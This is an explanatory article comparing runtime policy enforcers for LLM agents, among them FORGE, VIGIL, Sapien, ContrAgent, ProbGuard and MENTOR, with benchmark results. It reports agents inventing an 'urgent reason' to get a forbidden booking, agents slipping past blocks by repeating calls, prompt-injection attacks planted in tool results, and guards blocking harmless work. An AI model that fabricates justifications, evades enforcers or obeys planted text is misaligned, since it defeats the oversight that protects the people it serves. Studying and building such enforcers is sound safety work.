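With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks averaged 333 seconds without a guard and 480 seconds with Agent-C, a 44% increase. They averaged 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. The unguarded agent used 68 GB of graphics memory. Agent-C added about 2 GB, and DynaGuard added about 14 GB because it runs a second model.

The slowdown is worse for smaller models. On retail tasks, the average time more than doubled with Agent-C, from 130 to 272 seconds for Qwen3-14B and from 149 to 331 seconds for Qwen3-8B. The extra time must come from additional or slower model calls, not from longer outputs, because Qwen3-32B wrote slightly fewer tokens per call with Agent-C than without it on these tasks. Constrained generation and Z3 both add work to each call. Some of the additional calls are useful, because an agent that authenticates the customer and completes an exchange takes longer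 than one that gives up early.

A customer waiting in a chat would notice an extra two and a half minutes per conversation. Kamath and colleagues report times only for the Qwen3 models, so the delay with a commercial model is unknown.

### Faults in τ-bench

Some τ-bench tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The benchmark counts such a task as passed if the database is unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that these tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks without applying any ticket rule.

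An agent that does nothing would also break no prohibition, so its airline utility would be 38%. Agent-C's airline utilities range from 35.17% to 43.54%. Agent-C scored lower than the idle agent with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and less than six points higher with Sonnet 4.5. AgentSpec's 38.67% in the comparison it won was also close to the idle agent's score.

This scoring favors a guard that refuses calls. In an impossible task, blocking the forbidden change leaves the database as it was, so the task counts as passed. Qwen3-32B without a guard had an airline utility of 17.33%, so it must have failed more than half of the impossible tasks, by making a change it should have refused or by breaking some other rule. Refusing is the right result in those tasks, but the score does not distinguish an agent that checked the ticket and explained the rule from one that gave up after its call was blocked.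 Among the guarded Qwen3 models, the smallest has the highest airline utility, which would make sense if agents earn part of the score by doing nothing.

An agent can complete only 62% of the airline tasks. Judging by its overall airline score, Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C completed between 9% of these, if it also passed every impossible task, and 70%, if it passed none of the impossible ones. The same calculation for retail gives a range of 79% to 86%, so the retail results deserve much more weight. DynaGuard's utility in retail was between 7% and 10% for all three Qwen3 models, compared with 6% for the idle agent. In one conversation they examined, Kamath and colleagues attribute DynaGuard's low utility to the many calls it rejected.

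Other faults make scores too low. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors in the data limit any agent to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. They also judge the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For instance, a customer may ask to pay "with the credit card" when the account has several. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents, reports 24 airline tasks with known faults in grading or wording.

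*τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the leaderboard's page for the 26 remaining tasks, explains that some of the excluded answer keys contradict the policy. They require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel, or to issue compensation certificates without the required conditions. No agent can add to its utility on such a task, because none can both match the answer key and follow the rules. An unguarded agent can still add to its completion by breaking the policy, but an agent whose enforcer blocks the violation cannot. Some of the completion that may have been lost with Agent-C in the airline domain could therefore be due to wrong answer keys.

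Cuadron and colleagues have released a repaired version of both domains. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included fixes from several outside audits in its latest edition, *𝜏³-Bench*. Excluding faulty tasks can make a large difference to scores. The best accuracy on the Princeton leaderboard is 58.8% for all 50 airline tasks and 83.1% for the 26 without known faults.

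## How do checks placed between the agent and its tools compare?

Agent-C intervenes while the model is still producing a tool call, and can have the model write several calls before returning any refusal to it. A simpler design places an enforcer between the agent and its tools. The enforcer checks each finished call and either passes it on or returns a refusal to the model. It doesn't need access to the model's token probabilities, so a developer can change the model and keep the rules.

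### From proposed call to verdict

Suppose the shop's agent proposes its second reminder to customer 17 on Tuesday at 09:16. The decision then takes four steps:

1. The software that runs the agent's loop, often called the harness, holds the call back from the tool.
2. The enforcer turns the call into an event: send reminder, customer 17, Tuesday 09:16.
3. It tests the event against the rules and the history, without adding it to the history yet.
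4. If the call obeys the rules, the tool runs and the enforcer records the call and its result. Otherwise the history stays as it was, and the model receives a message such as "customer 17 got a reminder yesterday at 16:42, so wait until 16:42 today".

Sapien, the engine that uses regular expressions, tests a proposed call with `can_advance`, which changes nothing, and records a completed call and its result with `advance`. ContrAgent adds the proposed call to the trace as if it had happened, tests it, and removes it if it breaks a rule.

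To apply the shop's ordering rule and cooldown, the enforcer has to track which customers have authenticated and when each last received a reminder. Some systems keep the whole trace and search it at every call. ContrAgent keeps counters and, for each rule, a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. According to Xiao and colleagues, the time per check therefore does not grow with the length of the trace.

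### Triggers, predicates and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a rule language with three parts. A trigger is the event that activates a rule, such as a proposed call, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. Predicates are yes-or-no tests that must all be true for the rule to apply. The last part is the response. The shop's cooldown could look like this:

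```
rule @reminder_cooldown
trigger send_reminder
check
    reminded_in_last_24h
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The response `llm_self_examine` tells the model about the violation and has it plan another action. `stop` ends the run, `user_inspection` lets a person decide, and `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose.

The language has no temporal operators. `reminded_in_last_24h` is an ordinary Python function whose author has to write the code that searches the history. This makes the language very flexible, but the temporal part of the rule has no formal definition, and a conflict between two rules can stay hidden in their code.

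Wang and colleagues tested a coding agent on 750 dangerous instructions in 25 categories, with one rule per category. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The abstract's figure of over 90% is consistent with leaving out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs in the role of the user and let 58 run as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. A false alarm takes some of the user's time under `user_inspection`, but would block a harmless program under `stop`.

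In a simulated household, the rules prevented every hazard in ten categories of dangerous task. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With the rules, the agent completed 54.26% of safe tasks, down from 58.62%. One rule, which covered 96 dangerous cases, allowed the agent to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. Such a rule also blocks harmless pouring onto unlisted objects, which may explain part of the drop in safe tasks completed.

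OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for the household. Those rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases, and one banned all pouring, even to water a plant. In a third test, on a self-driving system without a language model, hand-written rules kept the driving lawful in all eight scenarios.

Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Waiting for a person to answer a `user_inspection` request adds to that time.

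### A solver query for each rule

Most of AgentSpec's tests concern the effect of a single action. VIGIL, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, builds history into the rule language. Its rules select events by tool, arguments, output and success, and then constrain their order. For example, an event may be forbidden outright, may need another event before it, or may need one after it. A variable ties two events to the same value. The shop's ordering rule becomes

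prec(*read* with customer = x, successful *authenticate* with customer = x)

where "prec" means that the event on the left may happen only after the one on the right. Both calls must include the customer number as an argument. VIGIL's events carry no clock time, and its bounded rules count events instead of minutes, so the language has no direct way to express a cooldown.

VIGIL checks a rule by writing the trace as a list of facts and the rule as one condition per event. It then uses the SMT solver Z3 to test whether the facts and conditions can all be true together. For example, the agent might propose to read an order for customer 22 when only customer 17 has logged in. The condition on that read requires an earlier login by customer 22, which the facts don't contain, so Z3 finds a contradiction.

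Z3 also returns a minimal unsatisfiable core, a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Here the core contains only the condition on the read, so VIGIL can identify which call violates the rule.

Agent-C uses the same solver but leaves the future steps open and looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules together. VIGIL looks only at the recorded trace and the pending call, where every value is known, so its queries are always decidable. But because VIGIL checks each rule separately, it can allow a call that makes it impossible to satisfy all the rules later, such as a refund that requires an e-mailed receipt to a customer who has opted out of e-mail. Agent-C blocks such a refund.

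Li and colleagues tested four checkers on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. Many of these violations depended on the order of events or on a value from an earlier step.

| Checker | Violating runs detected, out of 72 | Compliant runs flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which sets permissions for single calls | 40 | 47 |
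| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec did almost as well as VIGIL on household tasks, where a single action usually reveals the violation, with 231 detections to VIGIL's 234. Keeping the action history therefore helps mainly with rules that depend on earlier actions.

VIGIL's false alarms came from the rules, not from the solver, Z3, whose verdicts are deterministic. For each run, Claude Opus 4.6 translated the written instructions into rules in VIGIL's language. In one case, the instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that was rescheduling a single event.

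Detection also depends on how tool calls are turned into events. When Li and colleagues removed the step that works out which files and values a command refers to, the share of violations detected fell from 95.8% to 63.9%. Even with that step, VIGIL missed a script that wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file without the required check in between, because the trace showed only that the agent had started the script.

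VIGIL also raised 44 alerts in 216 runs with published "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. The researchers confirmed 34 of the alerts. In one case, a skill for the data platform Databricks required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was older than a certain version. The version check did not give the required result, but the agent continued.

Li and colleagues do not include task completion in their main results. They applied VIGIL to recorded runs, in which an agent cannot respond to a refusal, so the eight false alarms show how often VIGIL might block a compliant agent but not how many tasks would fail. The average delay was 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds to draft the rules. A company could draft the rules once and reuse them, which would also let a person correct the mistakes.

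### Causes instead of sequence

A single sequence of events can be misleading when several agents work at once. For example, a manager might approve a refund requested by one of the shop's agents, and a second later another agent might propose a different refund. The merged log would show an approval before the second refund, even though that approval was only for the first.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with FORGE, a system that keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results. An arrow runs from each event to the later events it may have influenced. No path leads from the manager's approval to the second agent's refund, so the approval does not count.

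FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a database language of if-then rules that can refer to themselves. The shop's ordering rule could be:

```
Earlier(a, e)  :- DependsOn(a, e).
Earlier(a, e)  :- DependsOn(a, d), Earlier(d, e).
LoggedIn(a, c) :- Earlier(a, e), Authenticated(e, c).
Deny(a)        :- ReadOrder(a, o), Owner(o, c), not LoggedIn(a, c).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The two `Earlier` rules collect every event that call *a* depends on, directly or indirectly. `LoggedIn` checks whether customer *c*'s login is among those events. `Deny` blocks the read if the order's owner has no such login.

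When an agent proposes a call, FORGE finds the message that produced it and waits until the graph contains everything that message depends on. It adds facts about the call and the authenticated user, and the Datalog engine derives everything that follows from them. A derived `Deny` blocks the call, even if another rule derives `Allow`. If the engine derives neither, a default applies. The evaluation always finishes, and the agent receives an explanation of any refusal. Xiao and colleagues point out that these policies can require an earlier event but not a later one, so FORGE cannot express an obligation such as sending a receipt after a refund.

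FORGE's guarantee depends on an accurate graph, just as any enforcer's depends on an accurate record. Palumbo and colleagues regard surplus arrows as conservative because they can cause extra blocking. This is true for a rule against sending out anything derived from a secret file, but when a rule requires an approval, a surplus arrow from an unrelated approval can let a call through. FORGE draws an arrow from every message in a model's history to its next message, so in a long conversation the rule must also check which refund the manager approved.

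The main test of task performance used τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, with 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, three models and four trials per task. All agents had the written policy in their prompts. With FORGE, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline domain and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. Because τ²-Bench scores the outcome and not the procedure, these are task completion rates with and without an enforcer. The Agent-C experiments lack this comparison.

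Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 model-task combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one call. The success rate in those combinations rose by 31.1 points. GPT-5.2 gained 14.5 points in the airline domain, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5. If some of these tasks count a correct refusal as a success, as τ-bench does, blocking a forbidden change can be enough to pass them.

FORGE had the opposite effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions, in which text planted in a tool result is meant to redirect the agent. The agents in the table ran on GPT-4o and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

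| Rules | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The information-flow rules forbid any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. The provenance rules allow such a call if the user asked for its effect and its target meets certain conditions. Both use the same enforcer, so the 29-point gap comes from the rules. The ordinary tasks involve no attacker, so false blocks probably account for most of the lost completion.

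In a system of five agents that assess drug side effects, FORGE eliminated all 40 unauthorized reads of US drug-label data across 15 runs, and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, because agents had to request approval and try again.

The median decision took less than one millisecond in the airline tests, where the average conversation lasted 70.7 seconds with FORGE and 67.1 seconds without it. On AgentDojo, the provenance rules increased the average run time from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds.

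### A new policy for each task

Fixed rules don't work well for general-purpose assistants, because the same bank transfer can be what one user wants and theft from another. Sapien, published in October 2026, therefore uses a new policy for each task. A language model drafts the policy and corrects it against a checklist before the agent reads any tool result, so text planted in a result cannot reach that model.

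The engine turns the policy into a state machine and tracks every way the agent's calls could match it. If none of these permits the next call, the agent receives the failed test along with its source code.

Some requests cannot have a complete policy at the start. If a user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the initial policy permits the agent to fetch the list and leaves a gap. Sapien fills the gap with a further policy once the agent has the list, so an attacker who can edit the list can influence what the new policy permits.

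Tiffany and colleagues measured task completion with four models. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy. On 20 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs across many applications, the four models together finished 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of permitted tools. On the full Toolathlon set, tested with one model, Sapien's policies ruled out 65% and the list 32%. Most of the remaining attacks used a call that the task required and worked through the content of a file or message, such as a false hiring recommendation.

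Even without an attacker, Sapien blocked 233 calls in the 108 Toolathlon tasks, and the agent resolved 84% of these blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs, but only 17 of these blocks led to a permitted call. Of the 20 affected tasks, 11 failed. Many of the AgentDojo blocks stopped the change the user wanted, and the agent had no other way to make it. In one case, the policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the request, but the database contained "London Luxury".

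Checking a call against the fixed parts of a policy takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy is slow. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without. On the shorter AgentDojo tasks, the average was 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without.

Sapien's guarantee covers only the policy that the model wrote for the task at hand, which nobody reviews.

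### Contracts between the agent and its environment

ContrAgent, published in September 2026, uses fixed rules written as contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee the agent must provide while the assumption holds. Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which has customer-service tasks in seven domains and scores permitted and forbidden requests separately. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no written procedure in the prompt, the agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks and withheld 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure in the prompt gave 64% and 94%, and having a second model judge every call gave 24% and 98%. ContrAgent added a median of 0.135 seconds per task.

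This is good evidence that blocking forbidden calls need not prevent permitted work. When the researchers replayed safe runs from 23 models, they found false alarms in less than 1% of runs for 19 models and in at most 4.5% for any model. However, in the healthcare domain, completion of permitted tasks fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after a block. The researchers also built the contracts from SOPBench's procedures, which are supplied as explicit structures of conditions. A company with a prose manual would first have to formalise it, and could make mistakes of the kind that caused VIGIL's false alarms.

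### Predicting a violation

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that intervenes before the agent proposes a forbidden action. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From past runs, it learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

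(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

where *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times past runs moved from *i* to *j*, *n*ᵢ is the number of moves out of *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of states that can follow *i*. Adding one to each count prevents a possible move from getting probability zero just because no past run contained it.

Suppose the shop's agent has made a refund but has not yet sent the receipt. In 20 past cases, it sent the receipt next in 18 and ended the run in 2. The estimated probability of compliance is (18 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 86%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard intervenes every time the agent reaches this state, although the agent usually sends the receipt without help. With a threshold of 80%, ProbGuard never intervenes in this state, and some refunds go without a receipt.

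A deterministic enforcer that blocks a forbidden call guarantees that this call will not execute in this run. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee is about the accuracy of its estimate. If *P* is the true probability of staying safe and *P̂* the estimate, then with enough past runs

Pr(|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true probability with at least 95% confidence. A state with an estimated 90% chance of satisfying the rule could therefore have a true chance of 80%, in which case one run in five from that state would break the rule. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past.

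The experiments did not reach even this level of assurance. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs, but their own analysis requires at least 185 for the weaker form of the guarantee in the driving tests and 530 to 100,000 for the stronger form in the household tests.

In the household tests, an agent without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed 59.38% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped every run with an estimate below 90%, these figures fell to 2.60% and 10.42%. When it instead warned the agent and let it continue, the figures were 14.07% and 47.74%. In simulated driving, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but the threshold used also triggered an alarm in every safe scenario. The threshold with no false alarms gave at most 15.84 seconds of warning. Storing the probabilities in advance kept the delay for the household agent below 50 milliseconds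 per decision.

### Checking the plan before the run

None of these enforcers can ensure that a receipt follows a refund, because the model decides what to do next. If the steps are fixed before the run, a program can verify in advance that the receipt will follow. Agentproof does this kind of check on workflow graphs, which show the possible steps and the routes between them, and CaMeLoT does it on plans.

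Suppose the shop's fixed plan for a refund is to authenticate the customer, read the order and make the refund. If the refund succeeds, the agent sends a receipt. If it fails, the agent opens a ticket for staff. The run ends in either case, and every successful refund is followed by a receipt. If someone adds a route that ends the run after the refund when the customer's e-mail address is missing, the checker finds a refund without a receipt and rejects the plan before any money moves.

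In the game between the agent and its environment, a fixed plan sets the agent's calls in advance, so the checker only has to go through the possible results. Loops create infinitely many routes, but the checker can still cover them all if the graph has finitely many states. With loops, it must also rule out retrying forever.

Some things cannot be known before the run. A tool may fail in a way the plan does not cover, and whether a cooldown is respected depends on when each step happens. If a workflow step lets a model make its own tool calls, checking the routes between steps does not check the calls within that step.

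The agent also can no longer depart from its plan when it learns something new. If a customer mentions a second order mid-conversation, the agent can help only if the plan already covers that case. The to-do list is harder still, since nobody can write the full plan before reading the list. The agent could make a new plan after reading it and have that plan checked, but the new plan would have to include any obligations not yet met under the old one.

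The table covers the six systems that act during the run. Their benchmarks differ, so figures in different rows do not show which system is better.

| System | Where it acts | What it guarantees | Effect on task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | before an action, after a change in the surroundings, or at the end of the task | the chosen response runs whenever the trigger occurs and the predicates are true | safe household tasks completed: 58.62% without, 54.26% with |
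| VIGIL | before each call, and at the end for obligations | no observed call breaks a prohibition or precondition in the drafted rules | completion not among the main results; 8 of 80 compliant runs flagged |
| FORGE | before each call or other controlled action | no controlled action executes if the policy denies it, provided the graph is accurate | τ²-Bench airline: 74.7% to 81.5%; retail: 86.3% to 87.4%; ordinary AgentDojo tasks with provenance rules: 83.7% to 62.5% |
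| Sapien | before each call, under a policy written for the task | no call executes outside that policy | AgentDojo: 1 to 5 fewer tasks out of 97; Toolathlon subset: 43 of 80 runs, against 45 |
| ContrAgent | before each call, with a reminder of open obligations at the end | no call executes once the monitor finds that it permanently breaks a contract | permitted SOPBench tasks completed: 91% without, 90% with |
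| ProbGuard | when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold | with enough past runs, a bound on the error of the estimate | household tasks completed: 59.38% without, 47.74% with warnings, 10.42% with stopping at the same threshold |

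## Does telling the agent what to do next work better than blocking it?

Telling an agent what to do next generally helps it more than only blocking it, but mainly on tasks the agent is supposed to complete. A block is enough when a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't let anyone cancel. But if the rules allow some way to reach the goal, the agent still has to find it after being blocked, and many agents don't.

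### How a refusal loses a task

The most common failure Anand and colleagues saw with other guards was repetition. They asked Gemma 4, an open model, to book a trip from Raleigh–Durham to Boise while the DynaGuard judge checked its calls. The judge blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, on the grounds that the user had not confirmed anything, though the manual did not require confirmation for this task. DynaGuard receives the calls that executed but not the ones it has blocked, so it returned much the same explanation each time.

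Agents also repeat calls after correct refusals. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues tested, the enforcer repeatedly refused a forbidden change, and the agent failed all five runs. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an experiment with five models, the small model Qwen3.5-2B was blocked 271 times for only 141 different forbidden actions.

A failed call in the conversation can make the model more likely to repeat that call. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in small models, using calls that failed for any reason. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. An error message added slightly to the effect, because it has to name the tool and the argument again. This favours messages that name a different call over ones that only explain what was wrong with the last call.

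Other agents give up when blocked. In a travel task from Anand and colleagues, the user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight, which the manual allows only for an urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and in five runs the agent booked no flight.

### Warning the agent or ending the run

An enforcer can also lose the task itself by ending the run. In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez published a comparison of three settings that use the same rules:

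- In the baseline, the agent runs freely and a program scores the trace afterwards.
- Under "block-and-warn", the program blocks a violating call and returns a warning. If the agent's very next call is identical, the program lets it through.
- Under "soft-block", the program blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

Each model had 360 runs in each setting. The agent had to follow a written procedure with loops and branches, making 2 to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools. Accuracy is the share of runs that end with exactly the right number. Compliance is a weighted score from 0 to 1, so a run that breaks one rule still gets partial credit, which it would not get under conformance.

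| Model | Compliance: baseline | Warn | Stop | Accuracy: baseline | Warn | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
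| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised mean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. But accuracy rose for only two models, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and fell by an average of ten points for the other five.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell the most. Without enforcement, it got 94% of the answers right, although its traces passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Under block-and-warn, it passed 66% of those checks but got only 71% of the answers right. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that many ordering violations are shortcuts, such as making several calls at once that the procedure requires in sequence. A shortcut can still produce the right answer, so enforcing the order may have blocked a working method,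 though whether that is a real loss depends on why the procedure requires that order.

Elkoussy and Perez say that stopping the run was the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their figures show that it was worst for three models by compliance and five by accuracy. It lowered mean accuracy by 13 points from the baseline. It can also lower compliance, because a run that ends early leaves required calls undone. The ProbGuard tests in a simulated household had similar results.

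Block-and-warn does not guarantee compliance, because an agent can override any block by repeating the same call. Models did so in 3,224 of about 135,000 recorded violations, or 2.4%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B caused around 96,000 of those violations, so the rate mostly reflects one weak model. A confused agent could also override a block by accident. If the shop's agent mechanically repeated a forbidden refund, the second attempt would pay out.

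Training on the same compliance score can also teach a model the procedure in advance. The gains from training Qwen3-4B carried over to the full benchmark, where accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78. The average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The trained model had higher accuracy and compliance than the much larger Gemma-4-26B-A4B did in any of the three settings. But on one short nested-loop task, the model got six of seven answers right before training and only one afterward.

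### Where a block is enough

Reddy and colleagues used much simpler enforcers, which they call gates. Each gate is a short program that reads the database before the agent changes it and rejects any change that would break a particular rule. They tested four gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, where a task succeeds if the database ends in the right state.

With GPT-4o mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same result, a rise from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In a single experiment with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

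For GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance.

One gate, which checks whether a customer may cancel a reservation, accounts for nearly all of the improvement. An audit found all 161 of its blocks correct. In one task, the user lies to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates passed this task in all 16 runs, and agents without them passed in at most one of 16. After this kind of block, the agent does not need to find an alternative, because the cancellation itself was the mistake.

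A gate that blocks legitimate calls can lower task success. The gate for baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of them legitimate, and success rose when the researchers removed it. In the retail domain, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Adding gates there reduced successes from 40 to 37 out of 64 runs, largely because a bug blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

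Every rejection included a reason, so Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the recovery may come from the message rather than the block.

### How MENTOR finds the next step

MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, blocks forbidden calls and gives the agent a permitted one. A company builds it once for each manual. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into LTL formulas about the order of calls and into separate constraints on the calls' arguments.

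A program turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment. Each position stores only what the rules still require, which means that many histories lead to the same position and the game graph stays finite.

At each position, the program marks calls that are *unsafe* or *progressing*. An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty. The agent may also make any other safe call, such as an extra lookup, so it can choose its own route instead of following a fixed plan.

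In the main example, a company's travel manual has three rules:

- The agent must check the distance before booking.
- It must not book a flight for a distance under 500 km.
- It may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

The user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The booking is an open duty from the start.

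| Proposed call | Verdict | Advice to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| book a train | block | check the distance first |
| book a flight | block | check the distance first |
| check the distance | allow (the result is 700 km) | the trip still needs a booking |
| book a business-class flight | block | book the flight in economy class |
| book an economy flight | allow (the airline confirms) | none, as no duty is open |
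| done | allow | none |

The game alone cannot catch the business-class booking, because booking a flight is a progressing step at that point. The problem is the argument. MENTOR therefore gives the solver Z3 the condition

class ≠ business ∨ (urgent reason ∧ no economy seat)

The rule allows a business-class booking only if there is an urgent reason. The history and the user's request show no such reason, so the class cannot be "business". The Z3 solver searches for a class that satisfies the rule, and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy class.

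Agents without a guard often reacted to the booking tool's own rejection by inventing an urgent reason. MENTOR checks the reason against the user's request, so an invented one doesn't help. In the one run where an agent tried this with MENTOR, MENTOR blocked the booking.

MENTOR rejects an agent's "done" while an obligation is open, but only for a limited number of calls. In the main tests, agents could make 40 calls, and after 25 MENTOR let them end the run even if obligations were still open. This keeps agents from getting trapped in a run, but it also means MENTOR does not guarantee that they meet their obligations.

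### Advice as text or as changed probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its advice as text in the tool's output. The agent then reads which rule it broke and which call to make next. If the call was allowed but the agent still has a duty to fulfill, the result includes a reminder.

With an open model, MENTOR can instead change the probabilities of the next token before the model writes the call. Agent-C's backtracking, by contrast, discards a call after the model has written it. If *p* is the model's own probability for a token, MENTOR replaces it with

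- 0, if the token can lead only to unsafe tools or would complete an unsafe argument value
- *p* + η*b*, if the token continues a progressing call
- *p*, otherwise

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the experiments η was 0.5. The counter *b* starts at 1 and grows with every step at which the agent does not make the progressing call.

Suppose the agent has checked the distance, and the model gives a 90% probability to checking it again and 10% to booking a flight. With *b* = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.6, so the probability of booking rises to 40%. If the agent checks the distance again and *b* rises to 2, the weights are 0.9 and 1.1, and the probability of booking rises to 55%. MENTOR still checks the finished call because it restricts each argument separately, and two values that are acceptable on their own can form a forbidden combination.

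Changing the probabilities helps models that ignore written advice. In one task, the agent must treat a patient with low magnesium, checking the inventory before handing out food. Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, tried to give milk at once. MENTOR blocked the call and told it to check the inventory. Llama tried the milk again, and the patient went untreated. With changed probabilities, Llama checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

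### MENTOR's results

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run would pass a task only 33% of the time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed.

| Domain | Agent | No guard | MENTOR, text | MENTOR, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANTRA airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34 | 61 | not available |
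| MANTRA airline | Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 64 | not available |
| MANTRA retail | GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 40 | not available |
| MANTRA retail | Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 26 | not available |
| AgentOrca bank | Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 |
| AgentOrca bank | Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 |
| AgentOrca healthcare | Llama 3.1 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| AgentOrca healthcare | Qwen3.6 | 87 | 92 | 90 |

Each domain has 39 to 57 tasks, so most figures have a standard error of four to eight points. Haiku's three-point gain in retail could easily be chance, but GPT-5.4 mini's 27-point gain on the airline tasks is unlikely to be chance.

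"Success" means something different in each benchmark. MANTRA, which the same four researchers built, checks the trace for required calls, their order and their arguments, so its score is close to utility. The airline and retail tasks are adapted from τ²-bench, with the customer removed because MENTOR does not handle conversations. AgentOrca is an earlier name for SOPBench, which Xiao and colleagues used for ContrAgent, but the published MENTOR figures do not separate permitted requests from forbidden ones.

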